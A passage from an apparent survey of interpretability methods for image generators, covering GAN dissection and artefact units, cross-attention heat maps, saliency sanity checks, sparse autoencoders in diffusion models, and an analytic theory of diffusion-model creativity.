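$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right)$$

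where g stands for generated, t for the true photographs, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. If each picture had only one number, this would be the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Lower is better, and two identical collections score 0.

Switching off the 20 artefact units cut the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time, against 49.9% for the random units. The gain therefore came from removing those units in particular. But the test used 10,000 pictures in which the artefact units were highly active, so a typical picture would improve less. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a summary of a talk on the same work, gives different figures for the test, 52.87 falling to 32.11, without explaining the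 change. The proportional drop is nearly the same, 39% against 37%.

The group also tried to find the bad units automatically, by computing a separate FID for the pictures that activate each unit most. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were among the 20 that a person had picked. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (Tousi, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) found a reason for the mismatch, which is that unusual pictures can raise the FID without being bad. In one layer of a church generator, the unit with the fifth-worst score out of 512 was active on pictures that looked natural.

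Tousi and colleagues kept the IoU but changed what they compared each unit with. They sorted 2,000 generated pictures by hand into normal and flawed, trained a classifier on them, and used a heat map of its decisions to mark the flawed region in each picture. They then looked for the units that overlapped most with those regions. This found better candidates, but several units shared each kind of artefact, so removing the top 20 left a texture fault in place until the researchers chose 15 units for it by hand. Removing more units shrank the stain in one picture but made the trees and the church worse. The researchers therefore stopped setting units to zero and instead reduced the output of the most suspect fifth of the units in the early layers, each in proportion to how suspect it was. This improved the FID more than either earlier approach. *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating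 Internal Units* (2021) later scored each picture from the generator's own activity, without hand sorting or outside networks.

### How far to trust the labels

To check their method, Bau and colleagues asked people to label all 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator. For each unit, five to nine people looked at the pictures that activated it most and described the highlighted patches in a word or two. For 201 units, at least half of the answers used the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace". The answers for the other 311 units fell short of that level of agreement. Some of those units may record several things at once, the superposition described earlier. *DUNE* (2026) shows how to split such a unit into subunits that add up exactly to the original. The 311 units still affect the pictures, so an account of the generator that covers only the other 201 leaves most of the layer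 unexplained.

The automatic labels have a different weakness, because the segmenter can only identify objects it has classes for. It gave confident labels to 154 of the 201 units that people could name, and most raters judged 149 of those labels accurate. The 47 units without a confident label included one that became active on white bands at the top and bottom of pictures, like those on a letterboxed film. People recognised the bands at once, but the segmenter had no class for them.

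In a few cases the disagreement went the other way, and the people may have been wrong. They called one unit "sofa" after seeing its top 20 pictures, but over 1,000 pictures it marked mostly ceilings.

The segmenter also makes mistakes about objects it does know. In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues give its average IoU on objects as 23.4%, so a unit's score measures agreement with a rather inaccurate segmenter. The segmenter does worse on bad images. When the researchers applied it to an older generator that made distorted bedrooms, they got units labelled "sky", "ground" and "building". They removed most of these spurious labels by ignoring units whose most strongly activating images had an FID of 55 or more.

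The most serious limit appeared in more general generators, where a unit's meaning can depend on the input. In *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) dissected generators that made 365 kinds of place and took a category as an extra input, or condition. They labelled the units under 20 different categories. Of the 1,024 units in one layer, 562 changed meaning between categories. The number was 663 in a second generator, which learned from categories that an algorithm had created by grouping similar photographs. Some units drew people under one category and trees under another, while units for water and sky tended to keep their meaning. Part of this may be noise, since a unit counted as interpretable with an IoU of only 0.04, and a weak match can easily switch labels. Even so, a label found under one condition is not safe to use under another,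 and a text-to-image model has a practically unlimited number of conditions because each prompt is one.

### What a generator leaves out

Dissection can't find a unit for an object that the generator never draws. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for these missing objects.

Researchers ran a segmenter over 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 training photographs and compared how many pixels each of 336 object classes covered. A church generator drew too few people, cars and fences. A bedroom generator from the same family left out people, cushions, carpets, lamps and several kinds of furniture. To compare whole generators, the researchers defined the Fréchet Segmentation Distance, which uses the FID formula with the pixel counts for each class in place of the recognition network's numbers. For bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for an older GAN,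 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for its successor, StyleGAN. The distance between two samples of real bedroom photographs was 5.57, which is the noise in the measurement.

Unlike an FID, this number can be broken down by class, which shows that StyleGAN's remaining error includes too few doors, wardrobes and people. But the count of people may be low either because the generator omits them or because it draws them too badly for the segmenter to recognise.

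To find out which, the researchers took a real photograph that contained the missing object and looked for the closest picture that the generator could make. Searching directly for the right random input worked on small generators but failed on a Progressive GAN with 15 layers. They therefore split the generator into its first few layers and the rest, G_f, and searched over the feature maps that enter G_f:

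$$x' = G_f(r^*), \qquad r^* = \arg\min_r\; \ell\bigl(G_f(r),\, x\bigr)$$

Here x is the photograph, x′ is the reconstruction, and ℓ measures how much two pictures differ. The researchers trained a network to run the generator backwards. The search starts from this network's guess and then makes small adjustments at each early layer. They call this method layer inversion.

Every picture the whole generator can make passes through G_f, so if G_f can't reproduce a photograph, the whole generator can't either. But if layer inversion finds feature maps from which G_f can reproduce the photograph, the whole generator may still be unable to make it, because the early layers might never produce those feature maps.

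A failed reconstruction might also mean that the search was poor. To rule this out, the researchers tested the search on the generator's own images, for which an exact reconstruction exists, and recovered them with over 99% accuracy. This is good evidence that the search works, though it might do somewhat worse on photographs.

The reconstructions left out some objects entirely rather than smearing or distorting them. Large human figures were missing, and the surrounding scene filled their place. When the researchers gave the bedroom generator a photograph of a dining table with a white cloth, it produced something like a bed with a white sheet.

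The generator dropped people even though they are more common than fountains in the church photographs, so rarity does not explain which objects it omits. Bau and colleagues suppose that a GAN can skip whatever is hard to draw and still produce pictures of high average quality, but they do not explain why it skips one class and keeps another.

In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in text-to-image models. They gave the captions of real photographs to four models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, and compared the generated images with the photographs. Instead of the segmenter's 336 classes, they used 32,000 visual concepts that a small network had extracted from an existing image-recognition model. They gave each concept a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means that it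 is as prominent in the generated images as in the real ones, and called concepts below 0.1 suppressed and those above 0.9 exaggerated. The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, and the exaggerated ones included palm trees and wooden backgrounds.

Bohacek and colleagues kept the comparison of statistics but dropped the inversion. They use only each model's prompts and the pictures it produces, so their test can run on any model that accepts prompts, including one whose weights are secret. However, the test measures how often something appears, not whether the model could draw it. If a photograph contains a bird feeder that its caption doesn't mention, a model given that caption has no particular reason to include one.

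### What later work kept

Checking an intervention against a control is the practice that has lasted best. *GAN Dissection* compares its 20 artefact units with 20 random ones. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) switches off 140 channels that respond to visual illusions and compares the effect with that of switching off each of 500 random sets of 140. The 500 sets show how much the effect varies by chance, so a reader can judge how unusual the chosen set is.

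Removing an equal number of random units may be too weak a control. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) switched off channels in five recent transformer models. Removing the channels with the largest activity statistics damaged the pictures badly, while removing the same number from the bottom of the ranking did little. If a few channels matter that much, a random set will usually miss them. When removing 20 highly active units makes an object vanish, a better control is to remove other highly active units. Otherwise, the result may show only that the original 20 matter to the whole image.

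Researchers have largely stopped expecting each unit to represent one object. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) measured how much each filter of a face-generating GAN contributes to parts of the picture, grouped filters with similar contributions, and removed whole groups. Without the brown-hair group, the generator made blond people, and without the teeth group, it made faces that smiled with closed lips. The faces stayed realistic up to a point. Bau and colleagues saw the same behaviour in generated images of churches, where removing the trees left a plausible building.

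The method has had less success with convolutional denoisers. Kadkhodaie and Mallat (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, found that each picture activates only a small share of the channels in the middle block of a U-Net. When they grouped pictures by which channels were active, pictures in the same group shared textures, small details and overall layout, but the groups only partly corresponded to kinds of object. A network can learn to remove noise without sorting pictures by the objects in them, so it may not have a "table channel" to find.

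Most current work therefore starts from sparse features, which are combinations of units that a second network picks out, instead of single units. It also no longer uses a fixed list of object names. In *SAeUron* (2025), the language model GPT-4o describes a diffusion model's feature from the regions where it is active, for example as the faces and ears of rabbits. Such a description could cover the letterbox bands that the segmenter had no name for, but the label then depends on another model's judgement, which someone still has to check.

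## Heat maps, directions and sparse features in text-to-image models

Unit-by-unit dissection is harder in a text-to-image model, which has a prompt, dozens of denoising steps and many units that each respond to several concepts. Some researchers instead draw heat maps that link a word of the prompt to a region of the picture. Others look for a direction, a fixed combination of changes to many units that alters one attribute, such as a smile. Much of the recent work uses sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into thousands of candidate features.

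### Linking words to regions

In a cross-attention layer, the weights for a single word form a small map over the grid, with high values where the layer drew heavily on that word. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined these maps into one heat map per word for Stable Diffusion:

$$M_n=\sum_{i,t,l}\operatorname{resize}\bigl(A^{(i,t,l)}_{n}\bigr)$$

Here A is the grid of weights for word n, i runs over the blocks of the U-Net, t over the denoising steps, and l over the attention heads. Attention heads are parallel copies of the attention calculation with different matrices. "Resize" enlarges each grid to the size of the picture. In a 512×512 picture from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the innermost grid has 8×8 positions, so each value covers 64×64 pixels, which blurs the result.

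Tang and colleagues tested the maps for nouns by using them to outline objects, and asked people to rate the maps for other kinds of word. They then used the maps to study errors. Prompts that named two things of the same kind, such as two animals, gave worse pictures. The maps for descriptive adjectives spread too widely. The adjective may have altered the background, or the layer may have given it weight there with little effect on the image. Changing only the adjective while keeping the same starting noise would help show which happened.

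Later work has refined how attention maps are added up. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) scores each attention head by how strongly it responds to a given visual concept, so a map can use only some of the heads. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the maps from each denoising step separate, so a user can see two words compete for the same region.

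Even with these refinements, a heat map doesn't show how much each word contributed. The layer multiplies each word's weight by its value vector, so a word with a small weight and a long vector can contribute more than one with a large weight and a short vector. If two words have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and value vectors of length 1 and 5, their contributions have lengths of 0.7 and 1.5, but the heat map gives the first word the higher value. The text encoder also mixes information between words before this layer, so the vector for "dress" in "a red dress" already depends on "red".

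*BiasMap* (2025), a study of social bias in generated images, uses OVAM, a variant of the ordinary heat map method that can map words that were not in the prompt. It combines queries from the run that made the picture with keys from a separately supplied text. For example, it can produce a map of "woman" for a picture of a doctor. If that word was not in the prompt, it had no effect on the picture, so its map can only show which regions match it by the network's own measure. When the supplied text is the original prompt, OVAM and the ordinary method give the same maps. A heat map is therefore good evidence that a word matches a region, but weaker evidence that the word shaped it.

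Interventions give stronger evidence. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* describes Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that preserves an image's layout by controlling the attention maps while the text changes. The maps must therefore help to set the layout.

### Removing words from the prompt

A person without access to the weights can still change the prompt and watch what happens. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, turned this into a procedure called gSMILE, which extends LIME, the tool Creel discusses, to generative models. The program makes many altered versions of the prompt and runs the model on each. It measures how far each altered prompt is from the original (δ) and how far each output is from the original output (Δ). For these comparisons it uses the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that would turn one collection of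 points into another. Then it fits a linear model:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_j w_j\,\bigl(\Delta_j-\theta_0-\theta\cdot z_j\bigr)^2$$

The vector z_j records which words remain in version j. The weight w_j shrinks along a bell curve as δ grows, so small alterations count most. The size of each entry of θ is the importance of one word. The output is a heat map over the prompt and doesn't mark any regions of the picture.

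Dehghani altered the prompts given to models that edit a supplied picture according to an instruction, including Instruct-Pix2Pix. For "Transform the weather to make it snowing", prompts that kept "snowing" produced snowy scenes and those without it did not. The word has a causal effect, but most users would have guessed that, and the test doesn't examine the network's internal workings.

The linear fit fails when words interact. Suppose that removing "red" from "red dress" changes the picture by 0.3, removing "dress" changes it by 0.8, and removing both changes it by 0.85. A linear model that fits the two single removals predicts 1.1 for removing both. Any choice of weights gets at least one of these cases wrong, and the heat map doesn't show which.

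### A test that some heat maps failed

Neither kind of heat map can be checked against a known right answer. Heat maps for classifiers have the same problem, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, introduced tests that don't need one. The researchers reasoned that a map that explains a network must change when the network changes. For example, a sensitivity map of the network f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map. In one test, they replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, either cumulatively through the layers or one layer at a time, and compared the heat maps before and after. In another, they compared heat maps from a normally trained classifier with those from one trained on shuffled labels.

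Some popular methods produced heat maps that did not depend on the network's weights or training data. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among them. A method that mostly traces the edges in a photograph would behave this way, and its maps would look convincing even for a network that had learned nothing.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the task. Its test pictures contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked the right object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network, so it passed. Failing on one set of photographs therefore doesn't show that a method fails everywhere, but it does remove the reason to trust the method on those photographs.

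Attribution methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to unstated choices, such as what a pixel's "absence" means, and recommend that researchers report those choices with every heat map. Their survey covers only models that make predictions.

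The randomisation test would also suit word maps: scramble the cross-attention weights and see whether the map for "dog" still fits the dog. The queries come from features of the emerging picture, which already contain outlines, so a map might follow an object closely even when the word has little to do with it. Tang and colleagues checked that a noun's map outlines the right object, but that can't fully rule this out.

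### Directions for a smile or an age

A direction is a pattern that a person can add to the network's activity at an adjustable strength. In an early example with GANs, Radford and colleagues averaged the random inputs behind three generated pictures of smiling women, subtracted the average for women with neutral faces and added the average for men with neutral faces. Their generator produced pictures of smiling men from the result. The arithmetic was unreliable when they used one picture of each kind instead of three.

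A diffusion model starts from noise the size of the whole picture, or of its code, so researchers look for directions inside the U-Net instead, at its innermost layer. Kwon and colleagues' method, Asyrp, learns a shift Δh for that layer. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, give the update, here in the notation used earlier for diffusion models:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;P_t\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\Delta h_t)\bigr)+D_t\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\bigr)$$

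P_t is the current estimate of the finished picture, and D_t adds back the right amount of noise. The shift affects only P_t. To learn a smile, training adjusts the shift to move the picture towards "smiling", as measured by CLIP, a network that scores how well pictures match texts, and penalises changes to the rest of the picture.

The resulting directions change more than the intended attribute. When He and colleagues varied the strength of the Asyrp smile direction from −2 to 2, the smile grew, but the person's identity, hairstyle and apparent gender also changed. They suggest that the direction is a mixture of several simpler ones. They instead train a sparse autoencoder on the innermost activations, learn which of its features matter for a smile, and adjust only those.

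They score an edit by dividing the change in the target attribute by the average change in the other attributes. For smiles, the ratio was 4.47 with their method and 3.20 with Asyrp, although each figure varied by more than 2 between pictures. For "young", the ratios were 1.82 and 1.69. For "big nose", their method's ratio was only 1.06, so the unrelated attributes changed almost as much, on average, as the nose. A face-recognition network gave a similarity of 0.94 between original faces and unedited reconstructions, but only 0.57 after their smile edit and 0.24 after Asyrp's. These models each make one kind of picture and take no prompt, so the figures might differ for Stable Diffusion.

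Part of the difficulty may lie in the attributes people choose. Adobe Research (2025) describes a project, led by the doctoral student Rohit Gandikota, that began with sliders for things a person drawing a dog would think of, such as eyes and tails. The models' own variations looked more like a scale from golden retriever to pit bull, so the team built its sliders from the variations it found in generated pictures. The news article gives no measurements, but the observation is a good reason not to expect each word to have its own clean direction.

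### How a sparse autoencoder works

To find a direction, someone usually has to name the attribute first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) proposes a whole list of directions, and people name them afterwards. Its input is a vector h, the activity of one layer at one position of the grid. An encoder converts h into a longer vector s, and a decoder rebuilds h from s:

$$s=\sigma\bigl(W^{\mathrm{enc}}(h-b_{\mathrm{pre}})+b_{\mathrm{act}}\bigr),\qquad \hat h=W^{\mathrm{dec}}s+b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

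The matrices W and the constants b come from training, and σ is a non-linear function such as ReLU. Each column of W^dec is a feature, and the entries of s set how much of each feature goes into the total. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\bigl[\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert s\rVert_1\bigr]$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the sum of the entries of s, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The TopK design drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries.

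The list has more features than the layer has units because of superposition. In the earlier example, where windows, grass and wheels share two units, an SAE with three features could in principle recover the three arrows. But an SAE is trained only to reconstruct the layer's activations accurately from a few features, so those features need not match human concepts.

### A dictionary for SDXL Turbo

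Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo running in one step. The model's U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that receive the prompt through cross-attention. The researchers chose the four blocks that most affect the image and trained a separate SAE on each block's update, which is its output minus its input. They collected updates for 1.5 million captions on a 16×16 grid, giving 384 million vectors per block.

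Their best dictionaries have 5,120 features for vectors of 1,280 numbers, with 160 features active at each position. That is about 3% of the dictionary, but across 256 positions and four blocks it adds up to more than 160,000 active entries for one picture in one step. A readable explanation has to leave out nearly all of them.

To see what a feature does, the researchers added it to the update in a chosen area and looked at the resulting picture. The blocks seemed to specialise. Features from one block affected composition, those from another added or changed details and objects, and those from a third affected colour and style.

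RIEBench is a benchmark for editing images by transferring features inside the model. In one example, the model makes "a cute little pig with big eyes" and "a cute little bunny with big eyes" from the same noise. A segmenter marks both animals, and the program removes some of the bunny's features and inserts some of the pig's while the bunny is being made. A good transfer moves the picture towards the pig and changes little else. SAE features allowed finer control than single neurons or the blocks' whole activity. The benchmark has 296 such pairs in nine categories of edit. People checked beforehand that both pictures and both masks came out properly, so the results give little evidence about prompts on which the model does badly.

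The dictionaries also worked without further training on SDXL Turbo with four steps and on the original SDXL with 20. The active features stayed largely the same from one step to the next.

### From layout to texture

A one-step model has no sequence of steps to study, so Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps. They trained separate dictionaries for the beginning, middle and end of the run in each of three attention blocks, with and without the prompt.

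The researchers labelled the features with an automatic vision pipeline instead of a language model. The pipeline outlined and named the objects in generated pictures, and a feature received an object's name only if it was active in enough of the same area. With these labels, the researchers could predict from the first step where the objects in the prompt would end up. At that step, the model's own estimate of the final picture for "Several men walking on the dirt with palm trees in the background" contained nothing recognisable.

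Prediction alone could be a coincidence of position, so they also intervened. For the prompt "An apple in a basket", they strengthened the apple features in one quarter of the grid and subtracted them elsewhere:

$$\tilde\Delta_{ij}=\begin{cases}\Delta_{ij}+\beta\sum_{c\in C}f_c & (i,j)\in S\\[2pt] \Delta_{ij}-\sum_{c\in C}f_c & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Δ is the block's update, S the chosen quarter of the image, C the set of apple features, f_c a feature's column in the decoder and β the strength. Intervening at the start of the run moved the apples to the chosen quarter. In the middle, this no longer worked, but adding a style feature everywhere changed the style without changing the layout. At the end, only fine texture changed. Because the experiment sampled only three moments, it shows the order of these changes but only roughly when each happened.

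### Features that drift

Each dictionary has its own list of features, so there is no direct way to tell whether feature 12 at the start of the run is the same as feature 900 in the middle. Two studies from 2026 try to follow features through the run.

Yeung and colleagues give each position one code for the whole run, sampled at six steps. Most of a layer's activity carries over from one step to the next, so they subtract what a linear formula can predict and train the SAE on the remainder. Suppose a number falls by a tenth at every step: 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29. The formula predicts each drop, so the remainders are all zero. If the network adds 2 at the third step, the numbers become 10, 9, 10.1, 9.09. Every number from the third onwards has changed, but only the third remainder is nonzero, so a feature can mark the step where the change happened.

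About 64% of the features in this residualised dictionary had at least 60% of their effect on a single transition, against 4% in a dictionary trained on the raw numbers. The residualised dictionary explained more of the variance in the remainders (31% against 18%) but less of the variance in the raw activity (47% against 58%). In the main test, the researchers switched the prompt partway through, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known moments. A classifier given the changes in the residualised dictionary's codes found the right moment 45% of the time, against 31% for the raw dictionary and 25% for guessing. Separate dictionaries for each step did better, at 63%, but can't follow a feature from one step to the next. Reading the moment directly from the five features that changed most gave 60%. The researchers say that these five don't identify the kind of edit, and that the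 meaning and causal role of the features remain open.

*SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) uses a single dictionary of 10,240 features for all 50 steps of SDXL and for the same four blocks that Surkov and colleagues chose. Small adapters correct for differences between blocks and steps. The dictionary left 40.0% of the variance unexplained, compared with 49.2% for separate dictionaries in the style of Surkov and colleagues, and used 28.1 million weights instead of 104.9 million. The comparison is imperfect because the separate dictionaries worked on one-step runs.

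Using one list shows the drift. In the earliest of the four blocks, the average overlap between a concept's top five features and its top five at the start of the run fell from 0.746 to 0.485. The blocks nearer the output accounted for a larger share of the activity as the run went on. This drift is compatible with the stability that Surkov and colleagues saw, because they compared neighbouring steps and small changes add up over 50 steps. The features chosen for a concept also depend on the starting noise. With a different seed, the overlap between the top ten was 0.525, or about seven features in common.

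| Dictionary | Model | Activity it covers | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surkov and colleagues | SDXL Turbo | Updates of 4 of 11 attention blocks | 1 |
| Tinaz and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Updates of 3 attention blocks | 3 of 50 |
| Yeung and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Update of 1 cross-attention layer | 6 of 50 |
| Lei and Yao | SDXL | Updates of 4 attention blocks | 50 |
| He and colleagues | Models of faces, churches and animals | Innermost activations of the U-Net | 50, all in the noisier half |

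Four of the five dictionaries cover only what attention blocks add. Researchers chose these blocks because the prompt enters there, so they are a sensible place to look for named concepts. But the dictionaries don't describe the convolutional blocks in between, which combine these additions and pass on the result, or the decoder that makes the pixels. A feature labelled "fur" may record that an attention block added a signal for fur, but it doesn't explain how filters turn that signal into hairs. The same method could be applied to convolutional blocks, because a stack of feature maps also supplies a vector at every position.

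### Would a partly random dictionary do as well?

An SAE can explain much of the variance in its data while recovering few of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. When some features were common and others rare, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Tinaz and colleagues, Surkov and colleagues, and Lei and Yao all use TopK, while Yeung and colleagues use BatchTopK, a related design that was among the three weaker ones.

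The researchers then tested real networks, where nobody knows the true features. They fixed or restricted part of each SAE and trained the rest. In one version, they fixed the decoder's features at random values. In a second, each feature started at random and could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, which is an angle of at most about 37°. In a third, they fixed the encoder at random values.

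| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The interpretability score comes from testing a language model's description of a feature. Probing measures how well single features detect a known concept, and causal editing measures how precisely they change one fact in the output. The partly random versions came close on all four measures and were slightly ahead on causal editing.

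The result shows that these scores aren't enough to establish that an SAE has found the network's own features, since they hardly fall when much of the dictionary is arbitrary. Training may still achieve something, because part of every baseline was trained, and a feature at the 0.8 limit can still have a learned component 0.6 times its full length.

The networks were two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, so whether the result holds for image generators is an open question. The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026), which studied CLIP and DINOv2, networks that analyse pictures rather than make them. Most existing measures failed to distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones, but two new measures could. One matches groups of features to attributes that people had annotated.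 The other uses pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checks that the matched features respond in the right direction. Training an SAE on an image network therefore does add something, but most existing measures miss it. However, the untrained SAEs in this study were an easier baseline to beat than the half-trained ones used by Korznikov and colleagues.

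The same check would be especially useful on RIEBench. Transferring 160 features from each position of the pig moves most of the activity the dictionary can reconstruct there, so any dictionary that reconstructs well, even a partly random one, might pass. Surkov and colleagues compared their features with neurons and with whole activations, but a dictionary with frozen random features would be a stricter control. Results that use a few features at a time, such as the apple experiment of Tinaz and colleagues, are less open to this objection, though they would also be more convincing if compared with random features of equal strength.

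### Steering without explaining

A person can steer a picture with a feature without knowing why the model drew the original as it did. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 SAEs on two diffusion transformers in *D-Scope*. They found that, conversely, a clear interpretation of a feature doesn't establish that it can control the picture. Some SAEs reconstructed activity accurately while using few of their features. Doubling the steering strength of one feature didn't increase the requested change but nearly doubled the disturbance elsewhere in the picture.

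Steering can be enough for a company that wants its model to make fewer nude pictures, even without a theory of how the model draws bodies. Lei and Yao suppressed ten features per block on 139 prompts whose pictures a nudity detector had flagged. The detector then flagged only one picture, because of a bare foot. Styles were harder to remove. Suppressing 50 features per block weakened "cyberpunk" and "Van Gogh" but didn't eliminate them.

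To explain a particular picture, someone would have to show that the feature was active in the original run, that removing it removes the content being explained, and that removing an equally strong but unrelated feature does not. Even then, the model may be able to produce the same result in other ways, as the kitchen generator did when it drew large windows while its window unit was inactive.

The side effects of erasure suggest how much remains unknown. When Lei and Yao suppressed the features for a horse, the model sometimes put a person in its place, with the horse's outline or position, because the early steps had already fixed the layout. When they erased a green truck, the truck disappeared and the green spread into the background. One feature in the middle block was active on the bodies of cats, dogs and horses, so suppressing it for one animal can affect the others. The researchers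 found these effects by looking at the finished pictures, and could not have predicted them from the names of the suppressed features.

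## Predicting a model's images from its training set

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) started from the training images, whereas the studies of units, attention maps and sparse features look for meaning inside a trained network. They derived a formula for the best possible denoiser with the limits of a convolutional network. The formula contains no trained weights, and for small networks it predicts quite accurately which image a given starting noise will produce.

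### What a perfect denoiser would produce

A denoiser's best guess is an average over the clean pictures that could lie behind a noisy one, and because a training set is finite, anyone who has it can calculate this average exactly. Let x be the noisy picture, D the training set and y one of the pictures in it. The ideal score, the direction in which a perfectly trained network would move the picture, is

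$$s_t(x)=\frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\sum_{y\in D}W_t(y\mid x)\,\bigl(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y-x\bigr)$$

$$W_t(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\bigl(-\lVert x-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y\rVert^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\bigr)}{\sum_{y'\in D}\exp\bigl(-\lVert x-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y'\rVert^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\bigr)}$$

Noising multiplies every clean picture by √ᾱ, which shrinks it, and then adds the noise. The bracket in the first line is therefore the change that would turn x into the shrunken y. The weight W is the probability that x started out as y. It falls steeply as the squared distance between x and the shrunken y grows, and the weights of all the training pictures sum to 1.

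The simplest example in the paper has a training set of two pictures, one all black and one all white. Suppose they measure 32×32 pixels, and let black be −1 and white 1. The weights then depend only on S, the sum of the pixel values in x:

$$\frac{W_t(\text{white}\mid x)}{W_t(\text{black}\mid x)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;S}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\right)$$

Early in the run, when ᾱ is 0.01 and x is almost pure noise, the pixels might average 0.02. This tilt towards white is too slight to see, but over 1,024 pixels S comes to 20.48 and the ratio is 63 to 1, so the score points almost entirely at the white picture. The next step brightens x, which raises S and the ratio, and this repeats until the black picture has no influence and x becomes an exact copy of the white one.

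The same feedback occurs with any number of training pictures. The sampler reverses the noising process, which began at the training pictures, so a perfect reversal has to end at them. A network that learned the ideal score would therefore produce only copies. Real diffusion models mostly make new pictures, although large text-to-image models occasionally reproduce a training image. Kamb and Ganguli conclude that anything original in the output comes from the network's failure to learn the ideal score. Most such failures would produce incoherent images, so their theory has to explain why this one produces plausible shirts and faces.

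### Two limits of a convolutional network

One limit is locality, meaning that each output pixel depends only on the input pixels in its receptive field. The other is translation equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because each filter uses the same weights everywhere. Researchers had long regarded both as technical drawbacks that kept diffusion models from making perfect replicas, according to Live Science's *Researchers uncover hidden ingredients behind AI creativity*.

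Kamb and Ganguli looked for the function that comes closest to the ideal score, in mean squared error, among all functions with both properties. Any such function applies a single rule to the patch around each pixel. For a given patch, the error is smallest when the rule returns the average of the ideal score at the patch's centre, taken over every noisy picture and every position where that patch could occur. This average works out to be the score of the noisy patches themselves, as if the patches were the training data. The result therefore has the same form as the ideal score:

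$$M_t[x](p)=\frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\sum_{u\in P(D)}W_t(u\mid x,p)\,\bigl(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,u_0-x_p\bigr)$$

$$W_t(u\mid x,p)=\frac{\exp\bigl(-\lVert x_{\Omega(p)}-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,u\rVert^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\bigr)}{\sum_{u'\in P(D)}\exp\bigl(-\lVert x_{\Omega(p)}-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,u'\rVert^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\bigr)}$$

Here Ω(p) is the square patch around pixel p, P(D) is the set of all patches of that size in the training images, u is one of those patches, and u₀ is the value at its centre. The paper calls this formula, run in the usual denoising loop, the equivariant local score (ELS) machine.

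With equivariance alone, the model produces whole training images, shifted sideways or up and down. With locality alone, it becomes the local score (LS) machine, which compares each patch only with training patches from the same place, so an eye can appear only where some training image had one. With both limits, a patch from anywhere in the training set can appear anywhere in the new image.

The ELS machine can make new pictures because W depends on the pixel p. Under the ideal score, all pixels share one set of weights, so the whole picture moves towards one training picture. In the ELS machine, one corner can move towards a patch from one photograph while the opposite corner moves towards a patch from another. Neighbouring pixels have overlapping patches, which keeps adjacent pieces compatible. A patch also contains less evidence than a whole picture. In the black-and-white example, a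 3×3 patch with the same average of 0.02 has a sum of only 0.18, and the ratio of white to black is 1.04 to 1 instead of 63 to 1.

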